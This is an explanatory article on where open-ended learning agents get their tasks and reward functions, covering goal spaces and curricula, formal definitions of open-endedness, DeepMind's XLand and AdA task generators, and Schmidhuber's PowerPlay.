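# Where open-ended learning agents get their tasks and reward functions

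## Tasks, rewards and the range of human goals

In artificial intelligence, an "open-ended learning agent" is a program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that is meant to keep learning new abilities for as long as it runs. It has no final task. The idea grew out of work on artificial evolution and on robots that develop somewhat like children, and it has become popular. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the phrase.

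An open-ended learning agent needs a steady supply of new tasks and a way to tell success from failure on each one. In most existing systems, both come from a set that people designed before training, and the limits of that set largely determine what the agent can become good at.

### How reinforcement learning works

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop between an agent and an environment, which might be a simulated maze, a web browser or a real room. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, often a partial one (in a maze, the stretch of corridor ahead), and takes an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed.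 A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total.

Later rewards usually count for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the rewards along the way are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Training therefore favours the quicker route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the agent runs forever, provided the rewards are bounded.

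A task is an environment together with a reward function. The same kitchen simulator gives one task if the reward function rewards a clean plate and a different task if it rewards a boiled egg. The mathematical definition does not specify where the reward function comes from, and an engineer usually writes it. This works for a single known job, but not for a robot that must face an unbounded series of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning*, a 2018 robotics paper, points out that the designers of such a robot do not know the tasks in advance, so they cannot define the right states, actions and rewards when they build it.

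### Goals and goal spaces

Designers train one agent on many tasks by telling it which task to do. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards what the description specifies. The policy takes the description as an extra input, so the agent can act differently in the same state depending on its goal. A single reward function can serve all the goals if it also takes the description as an input. Murphy gives the simplest case, a function that returns 1 when the current state matches the goal state and 0 otherwise.

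The goal space is the set of all goals that a system can draw tasks from. The goals may come from the environment, a person or another program. An autotelic agent represents, generates and selects its own goals, and learns to reach them. Choosing its own goals does not enlarge the goal space, though, and Sigaud and colleagues note that an autonomous agent may sample from the same limited set forever.

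*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a goal space. It trained agents in Minigrid, a simulated floor plan of square cells with rooms, doors, keys, balls and coloured squares. The agent sees only the five-by-five block of cells in front of it. One instruction is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A small state machine computes the reward. It stays in its starting state until the agent is in front of a ball, then moves to a second state, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent next reaches a red square. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

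The goal space here contains every goal that can be expressed with four commands (go to, open, pick up, put next to), four kinds of object, six colours and three door states. The condition "be in front of this object" alone has 49 versions, including those that leave the colour or door state unspecified, and there are about 288 million sequences of one to five such conditions. However, these commands cannot express painting a door or throwing a ball, so the system will never pose either task, however long training runs.

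### Choosing tasks and adding tasks

People who write about open-ended learning often confuse changing the curriculum with changing the task space. A curriculum is a rule for choosing which of the available tasks to train on next, so changing it affects which tasks the system draws and how often. Adding tasks that the system could not have drawn before requires changing the task space.

Curricula matter a great deal within their limits. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sampled instructions and floor plans separately, and most of the resulting pairs were impossible, such as an order to open a red door in a building without doors. Agents that trained on these random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. The researchers then picked pairs by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the agent's own return. Regret is zero both for impossible tasks, where no agent can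 score, and for tasks the agent has mastered, so this method favors tasks on which the agent can still improve. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so researchers estimate it, for instance by using the agent's highest return on that task so far. Agents trained this way did far better than those trained on random pairs.

One version of the experiment started with one-step instructions in single rooms containing one object. All other tasks came from small random edits that added a room, moved an object or lengthened the instruction. These edits alone produced hard problems, but all of them used the original commands and objects.

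*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) turns this into a general argument about what it calls static simulators. A simulator is static if the set of things that can vary in it stays the same throughout training. An Atari game that starts the same way every time is static. So is NetHack, a dungeon game whose layout differs from one play to the next, because its list of adjustable settings never changes. Such a simulator and the policies an agent might follow in it together fix a probability distribution over experiences. Exploration methods push the agent towards unfamiliar states and curricula push it towards useful settings, but both only change the order and frequency of experiences that were possible from the start. Learning therefore levels off once the agent does well across the available settings.

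Their running example is a virtual assistant that shops and searches the web for its user. If its makers train it in a fixed simulation of the web, a good exploration method may lead it to explore the whole simulation, but it will never see a style of page that the simulation lacks.

This argument is about a ceiling and doesn't show how close any particular system is to it. The agents trained on random pairs in Minigrid were far below theirs, so the thing to fix was their curriculum. The distinction is also partly a matter of convention. Jiang and colleagues observe in a footnote that one could number all possible environments and combine them into a single enormous one, in which "adding an environment" would just mean visiting a new region. The question to ask about a real system is therefore what its task generator can output, whatever its makers call the parts.

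New tasks can come from either half of the definition. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish task scaling, which sets more goals under fixed rules, from environment scaling, which builds environments with new rules. Both differ from collecting more experience of the same tasks. By their test, an environment is new if some way of acting in it would produce a different pattern of observations and feedback, so rewriting the code without changing the agent's experience doesn't create a new one. However, they use "task scaling" more loosely than to mean adding to the task space. They cite *Beyond Fixed Tasks* as an example, although its vocabulary of instructions stays fixed.

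### The problem problem

If curricula cannot enlarge the task space, people have to, and researchers have mostly done so by building environments by hand, one at a time. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) compare this work to designing video games and say it cannot scale indefinitely. They call this the "problem problem", meaning the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments for learners to adapt to.

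They illustrate this with a solitaire game in which one player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones. Once a learner finds this by trial and error, more practice teaches nothing. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

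When a learner plays against an opponent that also learns, each player's improvement presents the other with a new difficulty that nobody had to design. Leibo and colleagues call a sequence of challenges that arises in this way an autocurriculum. This process can fail in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the players may cycle through the same few strategies forever. A program that forgets how to beat its old opponents can fall into similar cycles. Even when the process succeeds, as it did for the Go program AlphaGo, the designer's rules still determine what the challenges are about, so every challenge AlphaGo met was a challenge in Go.

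### Two definitions of open-endedness

Writers use "open-ended" to mean any of these things. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) applies it to training in which the designers know the full set of possible environments from the start and lack only the probability that the agent will later meet each one. Two groups have tried to define the word more strictly, and both definitions involve an observer.

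Sigaud and colleagues start from a process that produces "tokens", which can be goals, reward functions, behaviours or anything else. An observer considers the process open-ended if, after any time t, it will eventually produce a token that is new to that observer. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct tokens, so a finite set of goals does not meet this definition, even if it has 288 million members. Sigaud and colleagues concede, however, that an agent with a finite life might never notice that the set is finite.

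An infinite set of goals satisfies the definition rather too easily. A system that asks its agent to count to 10, then to 11, then to 12, qualifies as long as the observer accepts each number as new. So does one that asks a robot to move ever closer to its top speed. Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude such cases. The first is to assume a more demanding observer, who wants new tokens to be new in an interesting way. The second is to require a process that keeps producing new goal spaces as well as new goals within each, which they call second-order open-endedness. The counting system fails this requirement because it has only one goal space.

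Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the observer's side more exactly. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent. The observer has a statistical model that predicts artifacts from those seen so far. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error when the observer, having seen everything up to time t, predicts the artifact at the later time T, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

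- **Novelty.** For every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something less predictable lies further on.
- **Learnability.** For every T, and any two earlier times t < t′, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A noisy television shows why novelty and learnability are both necessary. If the set displays random static, the observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, after which no frame is harder to predict than any other. The static was learnable but is no longer novel. If someone instead keeps switching the set to a random channel with statistics unrelated to the last, the surprises continue, but the sequence isn't learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

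Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who would find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon, which they put at about one month of training for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a very large but fixed space of simulated tasks.

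Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that both definitions leave out improvement. An agent could endlessly produce novel, learnable policies without getting better at anything. Their alternative measures how much information about the environment an agent needs to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can reach rewards that require an amount of information that grows in proportion to time.

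They work this out for bandits, simple problems in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. If the list of actions is finite, the measure has a ceiling, because singling out one action takes only a limited amount of information. Even with an infinite list, the measure grows no faster than the logarithm of time if the values of the actions are independent draws from the same distribution. Their positive example has infinitely many switches, each of which loses reward on average, so the agent gains only by finding out which ones increase reward, and there are always more to test. Bandits are much simpler than the problems faced by agents that pursue goals in a changing world, but the result is a reason to doubt that an endless supply of tasks guarantees endless learning.

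### Which tasks matter

Novelty and improvement don't determine which abilities an agent ends up with. As Hughes and colleagues put it, "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage". They count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, who kept finding its play new and instructive, but it could only play Go. Even within Go, researchers later found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

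Any claim about coverage needs a set of tasks to cover, and Jiang and colleagues use the "tasks which humans engage in, would engage in, or would benefit from". They consider agent A more general than agent B if A performs acceptably on more of these tasks and at least matches B on every task that B performs acceptably. An agent that plays Minecraft very well still scores poorly by this standard because, as they note, it shouldn't be trusted to drive a car.

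The set of human tasks is not fixed. "Would engage in" includes activities that nobody has thought of yet, and people keep inventing more, so even a complete list would soon be out of date. For example, new products and websites create new errands for the virtual assistant. Leibo and colleagues make a similar point about institutions: human culture continually generates new "rules of the game", and people must adapt to them or fall behind.

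Whether a goal space covers a given human task is really three questions, which none of these papers separates in quite this way.

A goal is expressible if some reward function in the space specifies it. The Minigrid vocabulary can express "put the green key next to the purple square" but not "paint the door."

A goal must also be checkable, meaning that the system can compute success from what it observes. A goal space made of English sentences could include "cheer up a friend who has lost her job", but if the simulator records only where objects are, the system can't compute whether the friend feels better.

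Finally, the system must be likely to propose the goal. The Minigrid generator picks each step of an instruction at random, so any particular five-step instruction comes up less than once in 280 million draws, even though the system can express and check it. The problem gets worse as the space of tasks grows. A search over all programs could in principle reach almost any task a computer can represent, but Jiang and colleagues expect an unguided search to produce mostly malformed or nonsensical environments. A better curriculum can help the system propose such goals, but not goals that the space cannot express or the system cannot check.

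## XLand and AdA: goals built from a fixed list of physical relations

The Minigrid vocabulary in the last section had four commands. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a far larger goal space that works on the same principle. Its environment, XLand, is a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms, movable objects and up to three players. The objects come in three colours (black, purple, yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid, slab). Players walk around, pick things up and carry one of two kinds of gadget. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other sends an object or a player back to its starting point.

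### The goal language

XLand goals are built from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the current state of the simulation. A predicate applies one of four relations (near, on, seeing, holding) to objects, players or floors. Examples are "I am holding a purple sphere" and "the opponent is near the yellow cube." Every predicate has a negation, and in practice there are about 200 predicates in all. Predicates joined with "and" form an option, and options joined with "or" form a goal.

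Write φ(s) for the value of a predicate in state s, which is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. If φᵢⱼ is the j-th predicate of the i-th option, the reward for goal g at each step is

r_g(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only if all of them are true, and the maximum over options is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Take the goal "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding the yellow sphere". Suppose the agent is near the yellow sphere and can see an opponent, and neither of them is holding anything. The first option gives min(0, 1) = 0 and the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1.

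An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied, so it does best by reaching a rewarding state early and staying there. The agent's inputs include its own goal but not the other players' goals. They don't include its reward either, so it has to work out from what it sees whether it is succeeding.

Hide and seek needs only one relation. The seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). With one option and one predicate each, the maximum and minimum drop out:

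r_seek(s) = see(seeker, hider)
r_hide(s) = 1 − see(seeker, hider)

At every step, exactly one of the two players scores. The game leaves out much of children's hide and seek. The seeker doesn't start by counting with eyes shut, and finding the hider doesn't end the round, so a hider who gets back behind a wall starts scoring again.

### Counting the goals

Many strings in this language describe the same reward function, so counting strings overcounts goals. Take a vocabulary of two relations: A, "I am holding the purple sphere", and B, "I am near the yellow sphere". With their negations, there are four predicates. A goal with two options of two predicates each has four slots, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to write one. But A and B can be true or false in only four combinations, and a reward function specifies which of those combinations are rewarded. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible reward functions,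 and the 256 strings cover all of them. For example, "A and B, or A and not B" is equivalent to "A". Two of the 16 are useless for training, because one always gives reward and the other never does. A goal like "see a purple sphere or don't see one" is always rewarded.

At full scale, with 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each, there are 200⁹ strings, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Stooke and colleagues put the number of distinct goals at more than 10¹⁸ and the number of two-player games at more than 10³⁷, though their published bounds for exactly 200 predicates give between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ goals. Each game also needs a world, and a nine-by-nine grid of tiles alone allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. All of these goals are still about where things are, who is holding them and who can see what.

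### How the designers chose tasks

Most tasks drawn at random from a space like this are too easy or too hard to teach a given agent anything. Stooke and colleagues filtered them with a procedure called dynamic task generation. Their program generates a random task, then has the agent and a control player that acts at random each play it ten times. The task goes into training only if the agent rarely scores high, the agent usually beats the control player by some margin, and the control player does badly. One example setting rejects any task on which the agent scores above 450 in even one of its ten attempts.

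The best thresholds change as an agent improves, so the researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. From time to time, they replaced an agent with a copy of one that clearly outperformed it and slightly altered the copied thresholds.

This process ran for five generations. Agents in each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of other players. In the first two generations, an agent earned reward each time it switched its goal from false to true or back again. Under ordinary scoring, an agent that can't see its reward risks losing it by touching anything, so it learns to leave things alone. Rewarding changes in both directions removed that incentive.

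The final agent scored at least one point on 95% of held-out tasks. The rest were impossible even for people, mostly because they required making an unwilling opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. An agent earns one point by satisfying the goal for one of 900 steps, so this figure measures breadth much more than skill. To measure skill, the researchers compared each score with an estimate of the best that a mixture of their trained agents could achieve. The final agent reached at least 82% of that level on 90% of tasks.

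When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter and sampled tasks uniformly, the score at the tenth percentile fell by about 65%. The agent's failures also show how closely its abilities followed its training tasks. No training world contained a pit without a way out, and when the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there.

### AdA and production rules

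Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand to train an agent that works out unfamiliar tasks within minutes. The agent, AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), attempts the same task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each time. It keeps its memory between attempts and improves without changes to its neural network's weights.

XLand 2.0, the version used for AdA, adds production rules. A production rule has a condition, such as "a yellow sphere is near a black cube", and a list of objects. When the condition comes true, the objects in it vanish and the ones on the list appear. The designers can hide some or all of a rule from the player, who then has to experiment. In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player meets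 its condition, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

The goals became simpler. Bauer and colleagues dropped "and" and "or", so each goal is a single relation or its negation. They removed floors from the goal language and added one relation, touching, which is true when two objects are within a millimetre of each other. Most of the variety now comes from the rules that determine how the world behaves. To build a single-player task, their program picks a goal, then adds one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to produce the objects in the goal. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some rules that lead to dead ends.

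Bauer and colleagues estimate that goals and production rules alone give at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, assuming at most five rules and 20 objects. For training, they sampled 500,000 games in advance (each a goal with its rules) and 50,000 worlds, which combine into 25 billion tasks. Hughes and colleagues give 25 billion as the number of "possible task variants" in the environment, but that is the size of the training pool, and the full space is more than 10²⁹ times larger.

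### Two ways to pick from the pool

Bauer and colleagues tried two curricula. The first, no-op filtering, adapts XLand's filter by using a control player that does nothing. The agent and the control player each attempt a new task ten times. The program accepts the task if the agent isn't already good at it and the agent's scores differ enough from the control player's and vary enough between attempts.

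The second is prioritised level replay, a method from 2021 that selects tasks by estimated regret. AdA's version keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks. On each turn, with probability 0.2, it picks a task from the archive and trains the agent on it. Otherwise it draws a new task from the pool and has the agent try it without training. If the new task's estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces the one with the lowest.

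To estimate regret, the program uses the agent's own forecasting errors. The agent constantly predicts v, the return it expects from the current moment on. If its forecasts are right, the forecast at step t should equal the reward it then receives plus the discounted forecast at the next step. The size of the mismatch is

| rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ |

If the agent expects 10, receives nothing and then expects 4, the error is 6 (ignoring the discount). Like regret, the error is small both on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks it has learned are impossible, where it correctly expects no reward.

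Bauer and colleagues average this error over the last attempt only. In earlier attempts the agent is still exploring, so wrong forecasts there don't show that it is playing badly.

The estimate is rough because an agent can make forecasting errors even when it couldn't have done better. In a game of pure chance, for example, the errors would stay large forever. XLand 2.0 mostly avoids this problem because every attempt at a single-player task starts from the same state, except for the direction the agent faces.

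No-op filtering and prioritised level replay both strongly outperformed uniform sampling. Prioritised level replay also beat no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many attempts. With both methods, training moved from simple tasks to more complex ones, although neither measures complexity.

### AdA compared with people

For the human comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Because people remember tasks they have played, each player was given each task only once, with a set number of attempts between one and eight. Both the people and AdA improved with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few attempts. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

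The medians don't show the large differences between tasks. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In another task, AdA managed to combine eight objects on top of a narrow plateau without knocking any off, which the people didn't manage.

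AdA had practised in this world for 100 billion steps, and the people had done 23 warm-up tasks. The result therefore shows that AdA can learn an unfamiliar XLand task about as fast as a person can, but not that it could learn a card game, which XLand's task language cannot describe.

### Why keep the space bounded?

The first practical advantage of a fixed list of relations is speed. Each of Stooke and colleagues' agents went through about 50,000 steps a second, and every step needed a reward. The simulator already stores the position of every object, so checking whether two are close together takes almost no computation. If a judge took a tenth of a second to check each step, one agent would need 5,000 judges working in parallel.

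The controls, gadgets and basic physics are the same in every XLand task, so an agent that learns to carry a cube in one can carry a cube in the next. A fixed vocabulary for goals also keeps the agent's inputs simple. AdA receives its goal as six numbers: one for whether the goal is negated, one for the relation, and four for the shapes and colours of two objects.

Finally, small changes to a goal make small changes in one measure of difficulty. Stooke and colleagues define the exploration difficulty of a game as the fraction of combinations of predicate values in which no player scores. In the two-relation vocabulary above, "A and B" gives a lone player reward in one combination out of four, so its difficulty is 3/4. "A" gives reward in two, so its difficulty is 1/2. The rewards for the two goals differ in one combination out of four, and their difficulties differ by 1/4. For a single player,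 the difference in difficulty can't exceed the fraction of combinations in which the rewards differ, because changing the reward for one combination changes the number of unrewarded combinations by at most one. This smoothness makes it easier to find tasks slightly harder than those the agent has mastered. Bauer and colleagues give it as a reason to prefer XLand to Minecraft, where researchers don't control the whole simulator.

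This measure describes only the logic of goals, though, and their physical difficulty can change sharply. In one test, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. Logically, this is one of the eight true/false combinations of three predicates. Physically, the cubes have to be roughly in a line with the purple one in the middle, and the agent moved them around for about 50 seconds before it found a solution by chance.

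### Three human goals in the language

Writing some everyday goals in XLand's language gives a better idea of its reach than the number of goals does.

If the toys belong on the blue floor, the original XLand can express "tidy up the toys" as on(black cube, blue floor) and on(purple sphere, blue floor) and on(yellow pyramid, blue floor). The simulator can check this goal at every step. A generator that picks three of 200 predicates at random would rarely produce this exact goal, because there are about 1.3 million combinations, but it would produce many like it. XLand 2.0 has neither "and" nor floors, so it can't express the goal in this form.

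An XLand goal can't require an agent to knock before entering a house. Suppose a black pyramid is the door knocker and the blue floor is the inside of the house. The goal on(me, blue floor) rewards the agent whether or not it knocked. Adding near(me, black pyramid) with "and" requires the agent to be in both places at once. Adding it with "or" rewards the agent for being in either place, in any order. No other combination of predicates works, because the reward depends only on the current state. If an agent that knocked and one that didn't end up in the same state, they get the same reward.

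Production rules can fix this by making the knock change which objects are present. Suppose that when the agent comes near the black pyramid, the pyramid vanishes and a yellow sphere appears. The goal is now near(yellow sphere, purple cube), where the purple cube is fixed in place inside the house. The yellow sphere doesn't exist until the agent knocks, so the agent has to knock before it can achieve the goal.

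Prohibitions work similarly. In the test task Push, Don't Lift, hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, so lifting the wrong one can make the goal impossible to achieve for the rest of that attempt.

This repair has limits. The agent now has to carry a sphere into the house, which is no part of knocking. There are only twelve combinations of shape and colour to serve as traces, AdA's input has room for at most 16 rules, and the task generator never builds a required sequence of more than four. The event must also be one of the listed relations, so "knock politely" remains out of reach. (There are theorems, which a later section covers, about which goals that depend on history a reward function can express at all.)

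XLand has no goal for teaching the other player to climb to the upper floor. The closest is on(opponent, upper floor), which gives the same reward whether the opponent learned the route, followed the agent without paying attention, or was already heading there. Whether the opponent has learned anything depends on what it would do next time, which no XLand predicate describes.

Even the simpler goal of leading another player to a place was hard for the agent. Stooke and colleagues paired it with a player whose goal was to stay near it, and rewarded the agent when that player stood on a certain floor. The agent could have earned the reward by leading the player there, but it never did. After about 30 more minutes of training on this task alone, it learned to do so reliably.

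### Did AdA run out of new things to learn?

Hughes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AdA, think its novelty starts to level off after about one month. They attribute this to limits on the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network. They write that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. They say much the same of POET, a system that evolves terrains along with the agents that cross them.

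Their conclusion that novelty plateaus is less certain than it sounds. The AdA experiments measured scores, and inferring a plateau in novelty from scores takes some judgement. Bauer and colleagues trained AdA for four weeks, after a week spent training the smaller agent that it first imitated, and reported that it "had not reached convergence". That is compatible with a plateau in novelty, since an agent can keep getting better at familiar kinds of task without doing anything surprising.

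If novelty did level off, the more likely explanation is that the remaining tasks were too similar to those AdA had already seen, not that it had run out of tasks. AdA trained for 100 billion steps and spent 30 attempts of at least 75 steps on each task it picked, so it had time for at most about 44 million picks from a pool of 25 billion tasks.

Two of Bauer and colleagues' experiments support this. In one, they compared the full pool with a pool of 200 million tasks, made by pairing 50,000 games with 4,000 worlds. Agents trained on the full pool did better on held-out tasks, and the larger of the two networks benefited more. These runs were too short to use up even the small pool, so the number of tasks can't itself explain the difference. Agents trained on the small pool probably did worse because they kept seeing the same games and worlds in new pairings.

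In the other experiment, the researchers kept the number of tasks the same but put all of them in one empty room. Beyond a certain size, larger networks did worse there, whereas networks trained on varied terrain kept improving well past that size. The agents in the two settings had imitated different teachers, so terrain may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that a larger network helps little without more varied tasks.

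### Can other players supply the missing tasks?

Leibo and colleagues' answer to the shortage of tasks was to let learners challenge one another, and XLand was built for this. A rock-paper-scissors game in its language shows how it works. Two players have the same goal, with three options, one for each colour of sphere. The option for yellow is

hold(me, yellow sphere) and not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere)) and not(hold(opponent, purple sphere))

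so purple beats yellow. In the same way, black beats purple and yellow beats black. The best sphere to hold depends on what the opponent is holding, so each time the opponent changes its habits the agent faces a new problem, although the goal hasn't changed by a single word. But the new problems can also go round in the circle that Leibo and colleagues warned of, from yellow to purple to black and back to yellow. Keeping the best player from each earlier generation in the pool, as Stooke and colleagues did, makes it harder for an agent to forget how to beat old strategies.

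In practice, their agents barely entered the cycle. Against an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere, the fourth-generation agent picked up spheres more or less at random. The fifth-generation agent successfully stole the yellow sphere and kept it, but neither agent looked for the purple one.

Hide and seek gave better evidence for autocurricula. Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the fifth-generation agent during training and had every pair play each other in 1,000 worlds. The hiders improved for a while, then the seekers caught up, and this happened several times. The snapshots had never trained against each other, and hide and seek wasn't among the training games. The researchers suggest that the agent picked up these skills in other games, such as those where it had to keep an opponent in view while the opponent was doing something else.

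Other players therefore make XLand's existing goals harder and more varied. They also lead to behaviour that no single-player task would need, such as the way two copies of AdA divide the work when they share a goal. But they don't add goals, just as AlphaGo's opponents never gave it a game other than Go to play. No player can propose a new rule or a different way of keeping score, whereas people often do both, for example when children play tag.

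### Later work on such task spaces

Later researchers have kept the basic design of XLand and AdA while changing parts of it. XLand-MiniGrid, a public system, moves the goals and production rules to a two-dimensional grid, which takes much less computation to run.

The state machines in the 2025 Minigrid study by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues handle the order of steps more neatly than production rules do, because they track completed steps without needing an extra object.

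Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish adding goals from adding environments. Most of the variety in the original XLand's games came from setting different goals under the same physics. AdA's version added production rules, which change what happens when, for example, the agent puts a sphere next to a cube. By Zhang and colleagues' test, a new production rule creates a new environment, even though the list of relations stays almost the same.

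A programmer still has to add any new relation to that list. Bauer and colleagues wrote "touching" into the simulator, and a goal about painting or pouring would also need its own relation, along with physics for paint or water.

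## PowerPlay and the search through all computable tasks

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) takes the opposite approach to XLand's fixed list of relations by searching a space that includes every task a computer could pose and check. The procedure looks for a new task and a way to solve it at the same time, stores both, and starts again.

### What counts as a task

PowerPlay trains a solver, which can be an ordinary program or a neural network. A task consists of an identifier that the solver reads, a checking program, a time limit and a limit on the solver's size. While the solver works, the system records its observations, actions and internal states. The checking program then reads the record and returns yes or no.

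The checking program can be any program, so the space includes goals that XLand's language leaves out. To check "knock before entering the house", the program only has to confirm that a knock comes before the entry in the record. However, the system can check only what it records.

### The loop

At the start of each round, PowerPlay has a solver and a list of tasks that this solver can do. It then tries out candidate programs, each of which has a limited time to do three jobs:

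1. Invent a task.
2. Modify the solver.
3. Demonstrate that the old solver fails the new task and that the modified solver succeeds at it and at every earlier task.

PowerPlay keeps the first candidate that manages all three, then starts the next round with the modified solver. In *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012), Schmidhuber says he leaves the choice of task to the system because human teachers generally don't know which tasks the solver can't do yet but could easily learn.

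In the most general version, the demonstration is a formal proof, which the candidate derives from axioms describing how the solver works. Simpler versions rerun the solver on the old tasks. In the real world the old situation may never recur, so PowerPlay replays the recorded observations and checks that the modified solver still takes the same actions. This test even rejects a solver that has found a better way to do an old task. To save time, PowerPlay can track which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that a change could affect. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version that lets the solver forget a skill if overall performance improves.

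PowerPlay tries short, fast candidates first. In one version, it sets a time budget and gives each candidate of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of it. If no candidate succeeds, it doubles the budget. With a budget of 4,096 steps, an 8-bit candidate gets 16 steps and a 3-bit candidate gets 512. An 8-bit candidate that needs 10 steps therefore succeeds in this pass, while a 3-bit candidate that needs 1,000 can't finish until the budget doubles. The steps used for the demonstration also count, so PowerPlay favours tasks that are quick to verify.

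### Does it get stuck on trivial tasks?

The first tasks are likely to be trivial, such as copying the input to the output. Once the solver can copy any input, though, no copying task is new. Similarly, once the solver had learned to count, counting to 11, then to 12, then to 13 would no longer be new tasks.

Arbitrary associations are harder to exclude. "Answer 1 to input 0110" and "answer 0 to input 0111" can both be new tasks if no earlier rule predicts the answers. PowerPlay could give each such task its own unused part of the solver, and the change would be quick to verify because it wouldn't affect anything else. Schmidhuber argues that the solver eventually runs out of space and must then find shorter solutions that work for several tasks. He expects many systems to start sharing solutions before then, because tasks that reuse old solutions are often easier to find. PowerPlay also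 counts doing an old task faster, or with a smaller solver, as a new task.

Schmidhuber concedes that PowerPlay's search is greedy. It always takes the easiest next step, so a long run of easy tasks can keep the system from learning hard ones, at least for a while.

### The published experiments

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, tried the procedure in two small settings. In one, a neural network labels points in a square as 0 or 1, and the labels don't stand for anything. The system invents a task by choosing a point and requiring the opposite of the network's current label. The network has to learn the new label while keeping its answers for all the earlier points. The system spends about half of its search time on another kind of task, simplifying the network by shrinking its weights. The boundary between the two labels started as a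 straight line and became more crooked as tasks accumulated.

In the other setting, a network with 1,120 connections moves a small viewing window over a single photograph of the city of Lugano. Each new task is a set of input numbers on which the current network fails to halt in the time allowed. The system randomly changes a few connections until the network halts. Whatever internal state it halts in becomes the answer it must reproduce from then on.

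This system learned 340 tasks in eight hours on an ordinary PC. Of these, 67 were new sequences of actions, none longer than 27 steps, and the other 273 made the network simpler or reduced the computation it needed. A new skill changed 2.9 connections on average, although the search tried changing up to 15. Small changes tend to affect fewer old tasks, so they pass the retest sooner.

The loop therefore works on a small scale, and the network kept its old skills. But in both experiments the researchers fixed a narrow format for tasks in advance, so neither came close to searching all computable tasks. They also set no tasks of their own, so the results don't show whether self-invented skills help with tasks people might want done. Schmidhuber hopes they will, but notes that some outside tasks won't benefit and that the earlier skills might slow the search for a solution. He suggests occasionally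 inserting tasks chosen by people to steer the system in a useful direction. He also advises against running a general version on the open internet with control of physical devices, because its behaviour would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict.

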